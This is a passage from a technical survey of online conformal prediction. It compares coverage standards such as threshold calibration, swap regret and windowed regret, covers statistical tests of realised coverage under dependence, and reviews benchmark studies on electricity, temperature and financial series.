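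They then gave ACI and truncation the same guarantee, with κ = 2. ACI accumulated disagreements faster for all three values of b, even though it started at the ideal threshold. The simulation confirms the theory in a setting that satisfies its assumptions, but it does not test either method on dependent or drifting data.

### The width of the sets

A similar conflict arises when intervals are judged by their width. *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees* compares a method's average interval length with the length of the shortest fixed interval that, in hindsight, would have reached the target coverage. On exchangeable data, a method can match this length while its coverage falls short of the target by an amount that shrinks to zero.

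On arbitrary sequences, a forecaster cannot guarantee long-run coverage and also keep her intervals close in length to the best fixed interval, meaning the shortest one that covers the target share of outcomes in hindsight. Suppose the target is 50% and the outcomes in the first half of the sequence lie between 0 and 0.01. If the outcomes in the second half spread out between 0 and 1, the best fixed interval has a length of at most 0.01. If they shrink to between 0 and 0.0001, its length is at most 0.0001. A forecaster who covers many outcomes in the first half will have used intervals that are far too long if the range then shrinks. If she covers few, she has to cover most of the second half to reach 50%, and her intervals will be far too long if the range expands.

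A method can still guarantee intervals of reasonable length on every sequence if it is allowed to miss more often than the target rate. But the paper proves that any method with this guarantee must exceed the target number of misses by a constant factor even on some i.i.d. sequence, so no single method is optimal for both arbitrary and i.i.d. sequences.

### A record that is too steady

Coverage that stays too close to 90% can be a sign of worse intervals. Over a window of 1,000 rounds, even an ideal forecaster's coverage often differs from 90% by a percentage point. A method whose coverage is consistently steadier than this must be adjusting its sets to offset chance variation.

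Angelopoulos and colleagues saw this in their experiments on electricity demand and shuffled images. Over moving windows of 1,000 rounds, coverage stayed closer to 90% with a fixed step than with shrinking steps, but the fixed step achieved this by "overcorrecting". After a chance run of misses, it returned an overly wide set that was certain to cover. With shrinking steps, coverage fluctuated no more than it did with the best constant threshold chosen in hindsight.

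An ideal forecaster comes within two misses of the target of 1,000 in about 7% of runs of 10,000 rounds, so a single total that close is not suspicious. But if the count stays that close to its target throughout a run, the method must be adjusting the intervals to keep it there. That may suit a trader who pays a fixed penalty for every miss and wants to limit her total bill, but someone who relies on today's interval gains nothing if it makes up for last month's misses.

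## What stronger standards can be met, and at what price?

Threshold-calibrated coverage requires the share of hits to approach 1 − α on the rounds that used any given threshold. Wide sets this month therefore cannot make up for narrow sets that missed last month. Bastani and colleagues combine this requirement with group-wise coverage and call the result multivalid coverage. Group-wise coverage requires the same rate within each group on a list that the forecaster draws up, such as Mondays or peak hours, and the groups may overlap.

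The full-or-empty forecaster fails this test, because her full sets always contain the outcome and her empty sets never do. But she can pass a test that checks only coverage within each group. If the groups do not overlap, she does this by running a separate cycle of nine full sets and one empty set in each group.

### Correct coverage at every threshold

Vovk showed in 2002 that conformal prediction is already threshold-calibrated on exchangeable data. For arbitrary data, Bastani and colleagues propose the algorithm MVP (multivalid prediction). Without groups, it works as follows.

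1. Divide the range of possible thresholds into m bands of equal width. For each band, keep a running count of how far the hits exceed or fall short of 90% of the rounds that used it.
2. If every band has too many hits, use a threshold of zero, which almost certainly misses. If every band has too few, use the highest threshold, which certainly covers.
3. Otherwise, find two neighbouring bands, one with too many hits and one with too few. Choose at random between a threshold just below their common boundary and one exactly on it.

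Suppose the band from 10 to 20 dollars has three hits too many and the band from 20 to 30 dollars has two too few. A simplified version of MVP then picks 19.99 dollars with probability 0.4 and 20 dollars with probability 0.6. The thresholds are so close that they nearly always both cover or both miss. A hit at 19.99 dollars increases the lower band's error, while a hit at 20 dollars reduces the upper band's error. A miss does the reverse. When weighted by the size of each band's error, the expected effects cancel, because 0.4 × 3 = 0.6 × 2. An opponent who chooses the outcomes therefore cannot systematically increase the errors. This applies the idea behind defensive forecasting to thresholds. With groups, MVP keeps a count for every pair of band and group, and adds up the weighted errors for all the groups that contain the new case.

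The proof requires that scores rarely fall between the two neighbouring thresholds. This assumption is mild, because a forecaster can ensure it by adding a little random noise to the scores. After n rounds in a band, the expected coverage error is then of order 1/√n, apart from logarithmic factors. Even a forecaster who knew the correct threshold would see chance errors of that order. But the bound's constants are much larger. With 20 bands and no groups, the bound stays above 10 percentage points until the forecaster has used a band millions of times.

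MVP does far better than that in experiments. Bastani and colleagues compared it with ACI on predicting volatility in 20 years of stock returns. The two methods had similar overall coverage, and MVP's thresholds were more stable. They then disturbed the returns differently in 20 overlapping groups: every trading day, every second day, every third, and so on. MVP kept the right coverage in each group, but ACI did not. Finally, they presented the days in order of increasing score. ACI returned the whole range of outcomes on most days, much as in the earlier example with growing errors, while MVP's thresholds rose along with the scores.

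The main drawback of multivalid coverage is that it needs a lot of data. If the 50 or so Mondays in a trading year are split evenly among five bands, each band has about ten. Even with the correct threshold, the coverage rate over ten rounds has a standard deviation of 9.5 percentage points.

Threshold calibration also fails to fix two defects. A forecaster who never changes her threshold meets the standard whenever overall coverage is 90%, even if 900 hits come first and 100 misses follow. She can also meet it with a worthless score. With the random scores described earlier, a constant threshold of 0.9 passes even though it yields only full and empty sets.

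### Does a low loss imply coverage?

Another approach is to charge the forecaster for every threshold that turns out too high or too low. The usual charge is the pinball loss. For a score s and a threshold q, it is

(1 − α)(s − q) if the set misses, and α(q − s) if it covers.

With α = 0.1, the loss is 0.9 for each unit the threshold falls below the score and 0.1 for each unit it exceeds the score. Raising a fixed threshold slightly therefore reduces the total loss as long as more than one round in ten misses, so the best fixed threshold in hindsight is the 90% quantile of the scores.

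Regret is the forecaster's total loss minus the total loss of that best fixed threshold. The full-or-empty forecaster does badly by this measure. If errors are spread evenly between 0 and 20 dollars, the best threshold is 18 dollars, with an average loss of 90 cents per round. If she alternates between thresholds of 200 dollars and zero in the usual proportions, her average loss is 18 dollars per round, so her regret grows in proportion to T.

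Quantile tracking, the version of ACI that adjusts the threshold directly, is gradient descent on this loss. The slope of the loss is α after a hit and −(1 − α) after a miss, so the rule lowers the threshold after a hit and raises it after a miss. With a suitable step size, its regret grows only like √T. Its long-run coverage does not follow from this regret bound.

*The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction* (Ramalingam, Kiyani and Roth, 2025) gives a simple counterexample with a 50% target. The scores alternate between 0.5 and 1, and the thresholds alternate between 0.4 and 0.9. Every set misses by 0.1, for a loss of 0.05 per round. The best fixed threshold has an average loss of 0.125, because no single number is close to both scores. The forecaster therefore has negative regret but zero coverage. The same can happen with a 90% target if the thresholds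 fall short by 0.01 instead of 0.1.

On i.i.d. data, low regret does imply the right coverage if the scores are spread smoothly and the forecaster ignores the features of the new case. If she uses the features, low regret no longer guarantees the right coverage. Suppose a coin flip decides whether the score is 0.5 or 1, and the features reveal the result in advance. She can then set the threshold at 0.4 when the score will be 0.5 and at 0.9 when it will be 1, as before, and miss every time.

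One remedy is to use linearised regret, a stricter measure that replaces each round's loss curve with the straight line that touches it at the chosen threshold. In the counterexample, every line has slope −0.5, so raising the thresholds from their average of 0.65 to 1 appears to lower the loss by an average of 0.175 per round, and the linearised regret grows steadily. Liu and colleagues use a duality from online learning to turn bounds on linearised regret into bounds on the long-run coverage error.

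### Swap regret

Ramalingam and colleagues use a different remedy, swap regret. It measures how much the forecaster could have reduced her loss by replacing each threshold, on all the rounds that used it, with the best alternative for those rounds. In the counterexample, replacing 0.4 with 0.5 and 0.9 with 1 would have reduced her loss to zero, so her swap regret is 0.05 per round.

To see how swap regret relates to coverage, suppose that on the rounds with a threshold of 17 dollars, the errors were spread evenly between 0 and 20 dollars. Coverage on those rounds is 85%, and moving the threshold to 18 dollars would have reduced the loss by 2.5 cents per round. On rounds with a threshold of 16 dollars and the same spread of errors, coverage is 80%, and moving to 18 dollars would have reduced the loss by 10 cents per round. The possible reduction in loss grows with the square of the coverage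 error, so it is small exactly when the coverage error is small.

Ramalingam and colleagues prove this equivalence in both directions, for threshold-calibrated coverage and for its group-wise version. The proof assumes smoothness, meaning that no short interval contains too many or too few of the scores from the rounds that used a given threshold. Without this assumption, a tiny change in the threshold could alter coverage a lot, or a large change could leave it the same. Which scores fall in those rounds depends partly on the forecaster's own choices, so the assumption is harder to justify in advance than the one behind MVP.

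The equivalence lets forecasters use any of the many existing online learning algorithms with low swap regret. It also means swap regret shares the weaknesses of threshold calibration. For example, a constant threshold at the 90% quantile of the whole record has no swap regret, even if all the misses come at the end.

Ramalingam and colleagues extend ACI to provide group-wise coverage alone, without assuming smoothness. Each group has its own number, and the threshold is the sum of the numbers for the groups that contain the new case. Those numbers rise by η(1 − α) after a miss and fall by ηα after a hit. If a group's number starts at zero, it equals η times the difference between the group's misses and the count expected at rate α, so every group's coverage stays close to the target if the numbers stay small.

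The guaranteed limit on excess misses grows like √T, whereas for ordinary ACI it is constant. With 20 groups, α = 0.1, scores between 0 and 1 and a step of 0.05, the limit is about 720 excess misses in 10,000 rounds. That is 7 percentage points on the miss rate of a group that includes every round, and 72 for a group that includes a tenth of them. In the experiments, the numbers stayed far below their theoretical limits, and the method reached its target faster than MVP.

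### Good performance in every window

Total regret, like total coverage, can look good despite a bad month. It also compares the forecaster with one fixed threshold, which is a poor standard if errors are around 1 dollar in the first half of the record and around 100 dollars in the second half.

In *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, Gibbs and Candès (2023) tune ACI's step size as the data arrive. They run eight copies of ACI in parallel, with steps from 0.001 to 0.128, and use a weighted average of their levels. Each copy's weight shrinks exponentially with its pinball loss. In every round, the method also divides a small part of the total weight equally among the copies, so a copy that has done badly for a long time can recover quickly when conditions change.

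Over any window of a length chosen in advance, the average loss then exceeds that of the ideal levels, which may change from round to round, by an amount of order

√(log k/k) + √(V/k).

Here k is the length of the window and V is the total movement of the ideal level within it. To get from this to a bound on coverage, Gibbs and Candès need conditions like the smoothness assumption above. The next score's rank must be uncertain enough given the past, and the miss probability must not change too abruptly with the level. Even then, with no drift and a window of 500 rounds, the bound allows a typical gap of more than 50 percentage points between the coverage probability and the target.

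Their simulations are more encouraging. The data were independent Gaussian values whose mean jumped back and forth, by small amounts in the first and last thirds of the record and by large amounts in the middle third. The tuned method followed the jumps, but MVP did not, because it gives old rounds as much weight as recent ones. MVP was slightly better when the mean never changed. Adapting locally can also move the tuned method's long-run coverage away from the target if its settings are held constant. Gibbs and Candès found this bias too small to matter in their examples. It disappears if the weights adapt more and more slowly, but the method then also reacts more slowly to changes.

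Bhatnagar, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning*, bound the regret over windows of all lengths at once. Their method, SAOCP, starts a new copy of a gradient-descent rule in every round and gives it a limited lifetime, proportional to the largest power of two that divides the round's number. At round 96, for instance, this power is 32. The copies still running, whose number grows only like log t, are combined with weights that reflect their recent losses. If scores lie between 0 and B, the regret over any window of k rounds is at most

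15B√(k(log T + 1)).

When α = 0.1, the loss in a single round is at most 0.9B, so for T = 10,000 the bound is uninformative for windows shorter than about 2,800 rounds.

SAOCP did well when Bhatnagar and colleagues tested it on 4,227 daily series from the M4 forecasting competition, with 120 test rounds each and a 90% target. For each series, they recorded the largest coverage error in any window of 20 rounds. With a model built from decision trees, this error averaged 47 percentage points for split conformal prediction, 31 for an early version of Gibbs and Candès's method, and 21 for SAOCP, which also had the narrowest sets. By chance alone, one such window would often contain four or five misses, an error of 10 to 15 points, so there is little room for further improvement.

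### Low regret in every window is not coverage in every window

The counterexample with alternating scores also applies to windows. In any window of two or more rounds, the forecaster's thresholds of 0.4 and 0.9 have a lower loss than every fixed threshold, and in a window of one round her regret is 0.05. Her regret is therefore at most 0.05 in every window, yet her coverage is always zero. Bhatnagar and colleagues state that regret bounds and coverage bounds do not imply each other without assumptions about the distribution, and Gui and colleagues make the same point about regret over all intervals.

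The converse also fails, because the full-or-empty forecaster's cycle keeps her number of misses from differing from the target by more than one in any window. A forecaster who wants both properties on arbitrary data must prove each separately.

Bhatnagar and colleagues do so, but their long-run coverage guarantee is weaker than ACI's. For a single copy of their gradient-descent rule, the coverage error over T rounds shrinks like T^(−1/4), up to a logarithmic factor. Reducing the bound tenfold therefore takes roughly 10,000 times as many rounds, compared with ten times as many for ACI. The bound for SAOCP applies to a randomised version and depends on how smoothly the weights change. The coverage guarantee for individual windows requires further conditions on the distribution of the scores and holds only in windows where the scores' quantiles change little.

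### Conditional coverage when the distribution changes

A forecaster with a small cumulative conditional coverage error cannot output only full or empty sets, or make up for old misses with overly wide sets. Liang and colleagues show how small this error can be when the data are independent but their distribution changes at N unknown times. Their method, DriftOCP, relies on a drift detector.

1. Divide time into blocks of 3, 9, 27, 81 rounds and so on. In each block, use the 90% quantile of the scores from the block before.
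2. After each outcome, examine every window that starts within the current block and ends now. Take the absolute difference between its number of misses and the target number, and divide by the square root of the window's length.
3. If this ratio exceeds a limit for any window, declare a change and start again with a block of three rounds. Keep the current threshold until that block is over.

The square root comes from independence. If the threshold is right, the excess of misses over ℓ rounds has a standard deviation of 0.3√ℓ, so the ratio stays moderate at every length. After a change, the excess grows in proportion to ℓ, so the ratio eventually passes the limit. Checking every starting point matters because drift can produce too many hits for a while and then too many misses, and the two would cancel in a single count from the start of the block.

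If the score functions come from separate data, the cumulative error is at most of order

√((N + 1)T),

apart from a logarithmic factor. Split conformal prediction has an error of order √T on i.i.d. data, and N changes divide the record into N + 1 stretches. If these have equal length, each contributes √(T/(N + 1)), and the contributions add up to the formula. Over 10,000 rounds, it gives 100 with no changes and 200 with three, or average gaps of one and two percentage points before constants. Liang and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound, so no method that sets thresholds from past scores can achieve a better order in the worst case.

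For gradual drift over T rounds, let D be the sum of the largest differences between the score's distribution functions in successive rounds. The optimal order is √T + D^(1/3)T^(2/3), which is about 560 for D = 1 and T = 10,000. If the model is trained on the same data stream, similar upper bounds hold as long as changing one training point barely alters its forecasts.

The proof uses a detector limit of 24√(log 4t) for a block that starts at round t. With a 90% target, this limit is so high that the detector cannot trigger in the first 9,840 rounds, even if every prediction set misses. Until then, the method adapts only because each new block discards older scores. Prompt detection requires a lower limit, which the theorem does not cover.

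The more serious restriction is independence, which excludes most time series. If the errors again form a moving average of order 10, their distribution never changes, so N = 0. Yet misses cluster even at the correct threshold, so coverage given the past is far from 90% in many rounds, and the cumulative error of any constant threshold grows in proportion to T rather than √T. To avoid this, the threshold would have to respond to the latest errors, but DriftOCP keeps it fixed throughout each block. Clustered misses also make the counts vary by more than 0.3√ℓ, so a detector tuned for independent data would raise false alarms.

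The theorem can still apply to a dependent series if the model removes the dependence from the scores. It also applies if the scores are independent given the sequence of hidden states, such as calm and turbulent markets. Each change of state then counts as a change point, so the bound is useful only if states last a long time.

### Short intervals

None of these standards directly limits interval length. *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees* requires every interval to be at most μ times as long as the best fixed interval in hindsight or a chosen minimum width, whichever is longer. Its algorithm keeps the same interval until that interval would have missed more than αT of the outcomes so far. It then switches to the shortest interval that would have missed at most αT of them, stretched by a factor of μ.

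If outcomes lie between 0 and 1, μ = 5 and the minimum width is 0.0001, each replacement at least doubles the interval's length after the first few outcomes. The algorithm therefore uses at most about 14 intervals. Each may miss about αT times, so the total can be well over ten times the target. This bound guarantees nothing when the target is 10%, but it limits the miss rate to about 2% when the target is 0.1%. A matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can keep all its intervals this short on every sequence with substantially fewer misses.

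### Coverage for each case

Feature-conditional coverage is the strongest standard in common use. With continuous features, however, no method can guarantee it for all distributions and still give informative sets (see the first section).

One compromise is to require 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least a share δ of all cases, without listing the groups in advance. A forecaster can trivially meet this requirement by lowering the overall miss rate from α to αδ, because even if all the misses fall in one group of share δ, the miss rate there is at most αδ/δ = α. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* proves that no method can achieve an essentially shorter expected length, so the compromise hardly helps. For α = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, the forecaster needs 99% sets, which for Gaussian errors are 57% wider than 90% sets. For δ = 0.01, she needs 99.9% sets,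 which are twice as wide as 90% sets and require at least 999 calibration points to be finite.

Weaker guarantees are achievable. The forecaster can restrict the groups to a simple family, such as all cases within some distance of a given one, and what she gives up then depends on how rich the family is. She can also make assumptions about the distribution. For example, *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025) mentions a method that achieves approximate conditional coverage if the scores follow a mixture distribution. MVP avoids the impossibility result because it guarantees coverage only for a fixed list of groups.

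| Standard | Main assumption | Defect it excludes | Defect it still allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group-wise coverage | bounded scores | too many misses in a listed group | full and empty sets within each group |
| Threshold-calibrated coverage | scores rarely fall between two very close thresholds | wide sets that make up for misses by narrow ones | clusters of misses at one threshold; worthless scores |
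| Low regret | bounded scores | alternating full and empty sets | zero coverage |
| Low swap regret | bounded scores; smoothness for the link to coverage | thresholds that are consistently too high or too low | clusters of misses at one threshold |
| Low regret in every window | bounded scores | thresholds that lag far behind a change | zero coverage |
| Small cumulative conditional coverage error | independent data with few or small changes | full and empty sets; payback of old misses | poor coverage for particular features |
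| Length close to the best fixed interval | bounded outcomes and a minimum width | needlessly long intervals | many more misses than the target |
| Exact feature-conditional coverage | strong conditions on the distribution | too many misses in hard cases, offset by too few in easy ones | sets that are wider than necessary |

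## What can an observed coverage rate show?

Suppose a forecaster calibrates 90% prediction sets on 1,000 past scores and keeps the threshold fixed. The sets then cover only 85% of the next 250 outcomes. The distribution may have changed since the calibration period, or she may have been unlucky. To judge which is more likely, she needs to know how much realised coverage varies by chance when the method works as intended.

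### The standard error of realised coverage

Chance affects realised coverage in two ways. The test window may contain unusually many large scores, and the calibration period may have contained unusually few, which makes the threshold too low. Zhai and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the gap between realised coverage and 90% is approximately the difference between the correct threshold's hit rate in the test window and its hit rate in the calibration period, where the correct threshold is the true 90% quantile of the scores.

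If the scores are independent, these hit rates have variances α(1 − α)/m and α(1 − α)/n, where m is the number of test points. The standard error of realised coverage is therefore

√(α(1 − α)(1/n + 1/m)),

which is 2.1 percentage points for n = 1,000 and m = 250. The shortfall of five points is 2.4 standard errors, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance only about 2% of the time.

When the scores are dependent, σ² replaces α(1 − α). It is the variance of a single hit plus the covariances between that hit and the hits at all other times. Zhai and colleagues prove a central limit theorem in which the coverage error divided by σ√(1/n + 1/m) approaches a standard Gaussian distribution as n and m grow. The theorem requires a stationary series, a finite functional dependence Θ, and scores with a well-behaved density near the correct threshold.

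Clustered misses increase σ². Suppose the chance of a miss depends only on whether the previous set missed, and 64% of misses are followed by another. The correlation between hits k steps apart is then 0.6^k, and σ² is (1 + 0.6)/(1 − 0.6) = 4 times its value for independent scores. The standard error doubles to 4.2 points, so the shortfall is only 1.2 standard errors. A gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in four.

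The forecaster can estimate σ² from the calibration data. She cuts the 1,000 scores into ten blocks of 100, computes the hit rate of her threshold in each block, and multiplies the variance of the ten rates by 100. The block rates have a standard deviation of about 3 points if the scores are independent, and about 6 points if dependence quadruples the variance.

Ten blocks give only a rough estimate of the standard error, so Zhai and colleagues suggest a stricter cutoff for small numbers of blocks, based on Student's t distribution. For ten blocks and a 5% test, the cutoff is 2.38 standard errors instead of 1.96. Even if the estimate equaled the standard error for independent scores, the shortfall would be 2.36 standard errors, just below the cutoff.

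They tested these methods on two models of changing volatility. With the standard error for independent scores, a test that should raise false alarms 5% of the time did so 16% of the time in one model and 32% in the other, even with half a million points in each window. In the second model, realised coverage had a true standard deviation nearly twice the value for independent scores, so a fourfold variance is realistic. With the block estimate and the stricter cutoff, the false-alarm rate was between 4.7% and 6.2% with only 512 points in each window.

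Under the conditions of the theorem, split conformal prediction has marginal coverage close to 90% when n is large. A statistically significant shortfall is therefore evidence against those conditions, and drift is the most likely cause. A shortfall that is not significant is only weak evidence that the conditions hold, because with a standard error of 4.2 points, sets that really cover 85% of outcomes would still pass the test nearly four times in five.

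### Long memory

A series has long memory if its correlations fade so slowly that their sum is infinite. Realised coverage may then vary far more than the central limit theorem predicts, and its distribution may not be Gaussian.

Zhai and colleagues study errors that are weighted sums of past Gaussian shocks, where the weight on a shock from k steps ago decays like k^(−d) for some d between 1/2 and 1. Such errors drift slowly, so over a long stretch they may be centred on some value h instead of zero. If h is positive, errors above the interval become more common and errors below it become rarer. For small h these effects nearly cancel, leaving an increase in the miss rate proportional to h². A negative h has the same effect. Coverage over a window therefore depends on the average of h² across it.

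With short memory, a long window contains many nearly independent stretches, so this average of squares is close to Gaussian. With very long memory, a few slow swings dominate the window however long it is. The average then behaves like an average of only a few squares, which is not Gaussian because it cannot fall below zero but can occasionally be very large.

When d is above 3/4, realised coverage has a Gaussian limit and its error shrinks like 1/√n. Below 3/4, the error shrinks only like n^(1−2d), and the limit comes from a Rosenblatt process, which describes sums of squares under long memory. For d = 0.6, Zhai and colleagues simulated calibration and test windows of just over a million points each. The middle 95% of realised coverage rates ran from 84.3% to 94.0%, so coverage of 85% would not be unusual even after a million outcomes.

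Two standard methods that allow for dependence, a moving-block bootstrap and a Gaussian test with a corrected variance, raised false alarms in about 44% of these runs instead of 5%. Zhai and colleagues propose block sampling, which takes every pair of adjacent short stretches in the calibration period, calibrates on the first of each pair and measures coverage on the second. It then uses an estimate of d to rescale the resulting errors to the length of the real windows. Its false-alarm rate was 5.7% with a million points, but 13.9% with 4,096.

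For forecasts of hourly electricity demand in New England, 90% intervals calibrated on data from 2024 covered 91.2% of outcomes in 2025. If the scores were independent, coverage would lie between 89.1% and 90.9% in 95% of cases, so the usual test rejects the 90% target. Block sampling, which allows for dependence between scores, gives a range of 84.4% to 93.5%. By that range, 91.2% is consistent with the 90% target, as 85% over the whole year would have been.

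Such a wide range makes real failures hard to detect. The range also depends on the long-memory model, which Zhai and colleagues treat as a working approximation. A forecaster who mistakes slow drift for long memory will dismiss a real change as chance.

### Testing the sequence of misses

The order of the misses contains information that the overall coverage rate leaves out. Banks already test this order when they check their estimates of value-at-risk, a loss threshold that the actual loss should exceed with a chosen probability. *Testing Marginal and Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction for Non-Stationary Time Series* (Retzlaff, Schlembach and colleagues, 2025) establishes a formal equivalence between value-at-risk and conformal prediction, so forecasters can use the same tests. On simulated, electricity and financial series, the tests revealed problems that coverage and average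 interval width had not shown.

Paul Kupiec's test, from 1995, compares the number of misses x in m rounds with the target. It computes twice the logarithm of a likelihood ratio,

2[x ln(x/(αm)) + (m − x) ln((m − x)/((1 − α)m))],

and rejects the target rate at the 5% level if the result exceeds 3.84. For 37 misses in 250 rounds, or 85.2% coverage, the statistic is 5.7, so the test rejects. But the cutoff assumes independent misses, so clusters cause false alarms here as well.

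Peter Christoffersen's 1998 test compares how often a miss follows a miss with how often a miss follows a hit. If misses are independent, the two probabilities are equal. Suppose 25 misses in 250 rounds come in five separate runs of five. Kupiec's statistic is zero because exactly 10% of the sets missed. But 20 of the 25 misses follow another miss, while independence would produce two or three. Christoffersen's statistic is about 89, well above the same cutoff of 3.84. A joint test of "conditional coverage" adds the two statistics.

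Together, the tests check whether misses are independent and occur at the target rate, as the original theory implies under exchangeability. A method can fail Christoffersen's test and still have the right marginal coverage, as in the moving average of order 10. Failure is evidence that training-conditional coverage was not 90% in every round.

The test can easily fail to detect slow changes in coverage because it uses only neighbouring rounds. If the probability of coverage is 95% for 500 rounds and 85% for the next 500, the miss rate is 12.5% immediately after a miss, compared with 10% overall. That difference is too small to detect with about 100 misses. Passing both tests also does not show that the sets are informative, because the coin-tossing forecaster with her full and empty sets passes as often as an ideal forecaster.

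In *Marking-Aware Sequential VaR Recalibration for Standardized Option Books*, Zhong and Wu (2026) applied Kupiec's and Christoffersen's tests to 10% value-at-risk for six portfolios of stock-index options, each with about 1,000 to 1,500 trading days. A machine-learning model alone produced miss rates of 15% to 22%. They then corrected its thresholds with a weighted quantile of recent errors, much as weighted conformal prediction does, and the miss rates fell to between 9.9% and 11.1%. All six portfolios passed Kupiec's test, but two narrowly failed Christoffersen's, with p-values of 0.047 and 0.043.

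With the corrected thresholds, the portfolios' worst miss rates over any 50 days ranged from 20% to 26%. If misses were independent and occurred at the target rate of 10%, the worst 50-day window in 1,000 days would typically contain 10 to 12 misses, or 20% to 24%. Only the portfolio with 26% is above this range, and it is also one of the two that failed Christoffersen's test.

### When the method controls the rate

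A good coverage rate from ACI is weak evidence about its individual intervals, because the update rule enforces the rate. At the trader's settings, ACI can never exceed the target number of misses by more than 21. An excess of 21 passes Kupiec's test once there are about 1,300 rounds, so from then on ACI cannot fail the test for missing too often, whatever the data.

*Beyond Conformal Predictors* (2024) shows that ACI's guarantee on error rates holds for a much broader class of rules for producing prediction sets than conformal methods, because it follows from the feedback alone.

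Over a short window, ACI's coverage mainly shows how its working level has moved. Coverage of 85% over 250 rounds, when the target is higher, means that ACI has widened its sets relative to past scores. To judge whether the wider sets suit the coming rounds, a forecaster also needs to look at their width and at when the misses occurred.

### Comparisons of methods

Most benchmark studies report average coverage and width without formal tests. *Conformal Prediction Algorithms for Time Series Forecasting* (January 2026) compared eight methods on more than 3,000 monthly sales series. The forecasts reached up to 12 months ahead and came from ARIMA models, a standard family that predicts from past values and past errors.

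Five methods met the 90% target: split conformal prediction with a separate threshold for each horizon, ACI, Wang and Hyndman's multi-step method, a method that pools errors across series, and the ARIMA models' own Gaussian intervals. EnbPI, SPCI and a forecasting package's built-in conformal intervals fell short, SPCI by the most. Split conformal prediction had the best interval score, followed by the Gaussian intervals and ACI.

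The study measured coverage averaged over all horizons and series, so 100% on half of the series and 80% on the other half would count as 90%. The pooling method uses 99.2% intervals for each month because it aims to cover all 12 months at once, which makes its average coverage hard to compare with the other methods' coverage. The ARIMA forecasts also came from two software packages. All three methods that fell short used one package, while split conformal prediction and ACI used the other, so some of the difference in coverage may be due to the forecasts. Monthly data cannot test ACI's long-run guarantee, because with a step size of 0.005 the guarantee limits the shortfall to one percentage point only after 2,100 rounds, or 175 years.

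Oliveira and colleagues measured coverage at individual locations. They predicted 14-day average temperatures at 7,512 points around the globe from the average of the previous 30 years, and tested the prediction intervals on data from 2009 to 2022. Split conformal prediction, with one threshold per day for the whole globe, covered 90.9% of outcomes with an average width of 9.6°C. But the standard deviation of coverage between locations was 13 percentage points. Chance would account for less than two points of that, even if only one day in 14 counts as independent.

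Weighting nearby locations and recent years more heavily made the intervals up to 4% narrower, but did not reduce the differences between locations. ACI with a tuned step size, run separately at each location, reduced the standard deviation to about 9 points. Its intervals were slightly wider, at 9.7 to 9.8°C, and covered about 92%. Split conformal prediction took 3 minutes to run, the tuned ACI took 75 minutes, and the weighted method took more than 31 hours.

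In a second experiment, Oliveira and colleagues simulated a noisy random walk around a circle, which is stationary and β-mixing. Split conformal prediction covered 91.4% with an average width of 0.34, while EnbPI covered 86.6% with an average width of 0.15. EnbPI's coverage also fell far below 90% in some windows of 500 rounds. Fifteen further runs gave the same result. So EnbPI missed the target on this process, but a user who can tolerate more misses might still prefer its intervals, which were less than half as wide.

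Oliveira and colleagues also measured group-wise coverage on their minute-by-minute financial data, using a separate threshold for each market condition. When 500 calibration points were divided among the market conditions, coverage in volatile periods was 87.6% for the euro, 87.1% for Brent crude and 88.9% for the S&P 500. With 5,000 points, it was between 89.3% and 89.9%. The intervals did well in the groups they chose, but these results don't show how the intervals did in other groups.

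Stocker and colleagues simulated dependence and drift separately, averaging coverage over 50 runs, each with 300 calibration and 300 test points. On three stationary processes, most methods covered close to the 90% target, and EnbPI's intervals were the widest. When the mean of the series jumped at the start of the test window, the coverage of split conformal prediction fell to about 84%, while ACI and EnbPI stayed near the target. For independent scores, the standard error of such an average is about 0.35 percentage points, so chance cannot explain the drop. Exponential weighting also stayed near 90%, which is puzzling because, as they describe it, the method used only scores from before the jump. The experiment measured average coverage after a single sudden change, so it does not show how quickly each method recovered.

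Wang and Girolimetto compared five methods on electricity prices in New South Wales in April 2026, with forecasts 15 to 60 minutes ahead and about 2,400 test intervals per horizon. Widths and scores in the table are in Australian dollars per megawatt-hour, and lower scores are better.

| Method | Coverage | Mean width | Interval score, all horizons | Interval score, 15 minutes | Interval score, 60 minutes |
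|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal prediction | 90.5% | 53.0 | 89.1 | 58.1 | 118.2 |
| Weighted scores | 90.5% | 59.4 | 96.6 | 57.8 | 132.4 |
| ACI | 89.9% | 55.9 | 94.7 | 58.0 | 128.9 |
| PID | 89.0% | 52.8 | 94.5 | 44.8 | 147.3 |
| Wang and Hyndman's method | 88.9% | 47.2 | 90.2 | 56.4 | 121.4 |

Overall coverage hardly distinguishes the five methods. Even if misses were independent, a rate based on 2,400 outcomes would have a standard error of 0.6 percentage points, so all five rates are within two standard errors of 90%. ACI came closest to the target but ranked fourth on the interval score. Coverage over the most recent 100 intervals also fluctuated noticeably for every method.

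The data cover less than a month in one market, and the ranking of the methods depends on the forecast horizon. PID had by far the best score for forecasts 15 minutes ahead and the worst for forecasts an hour ahead.
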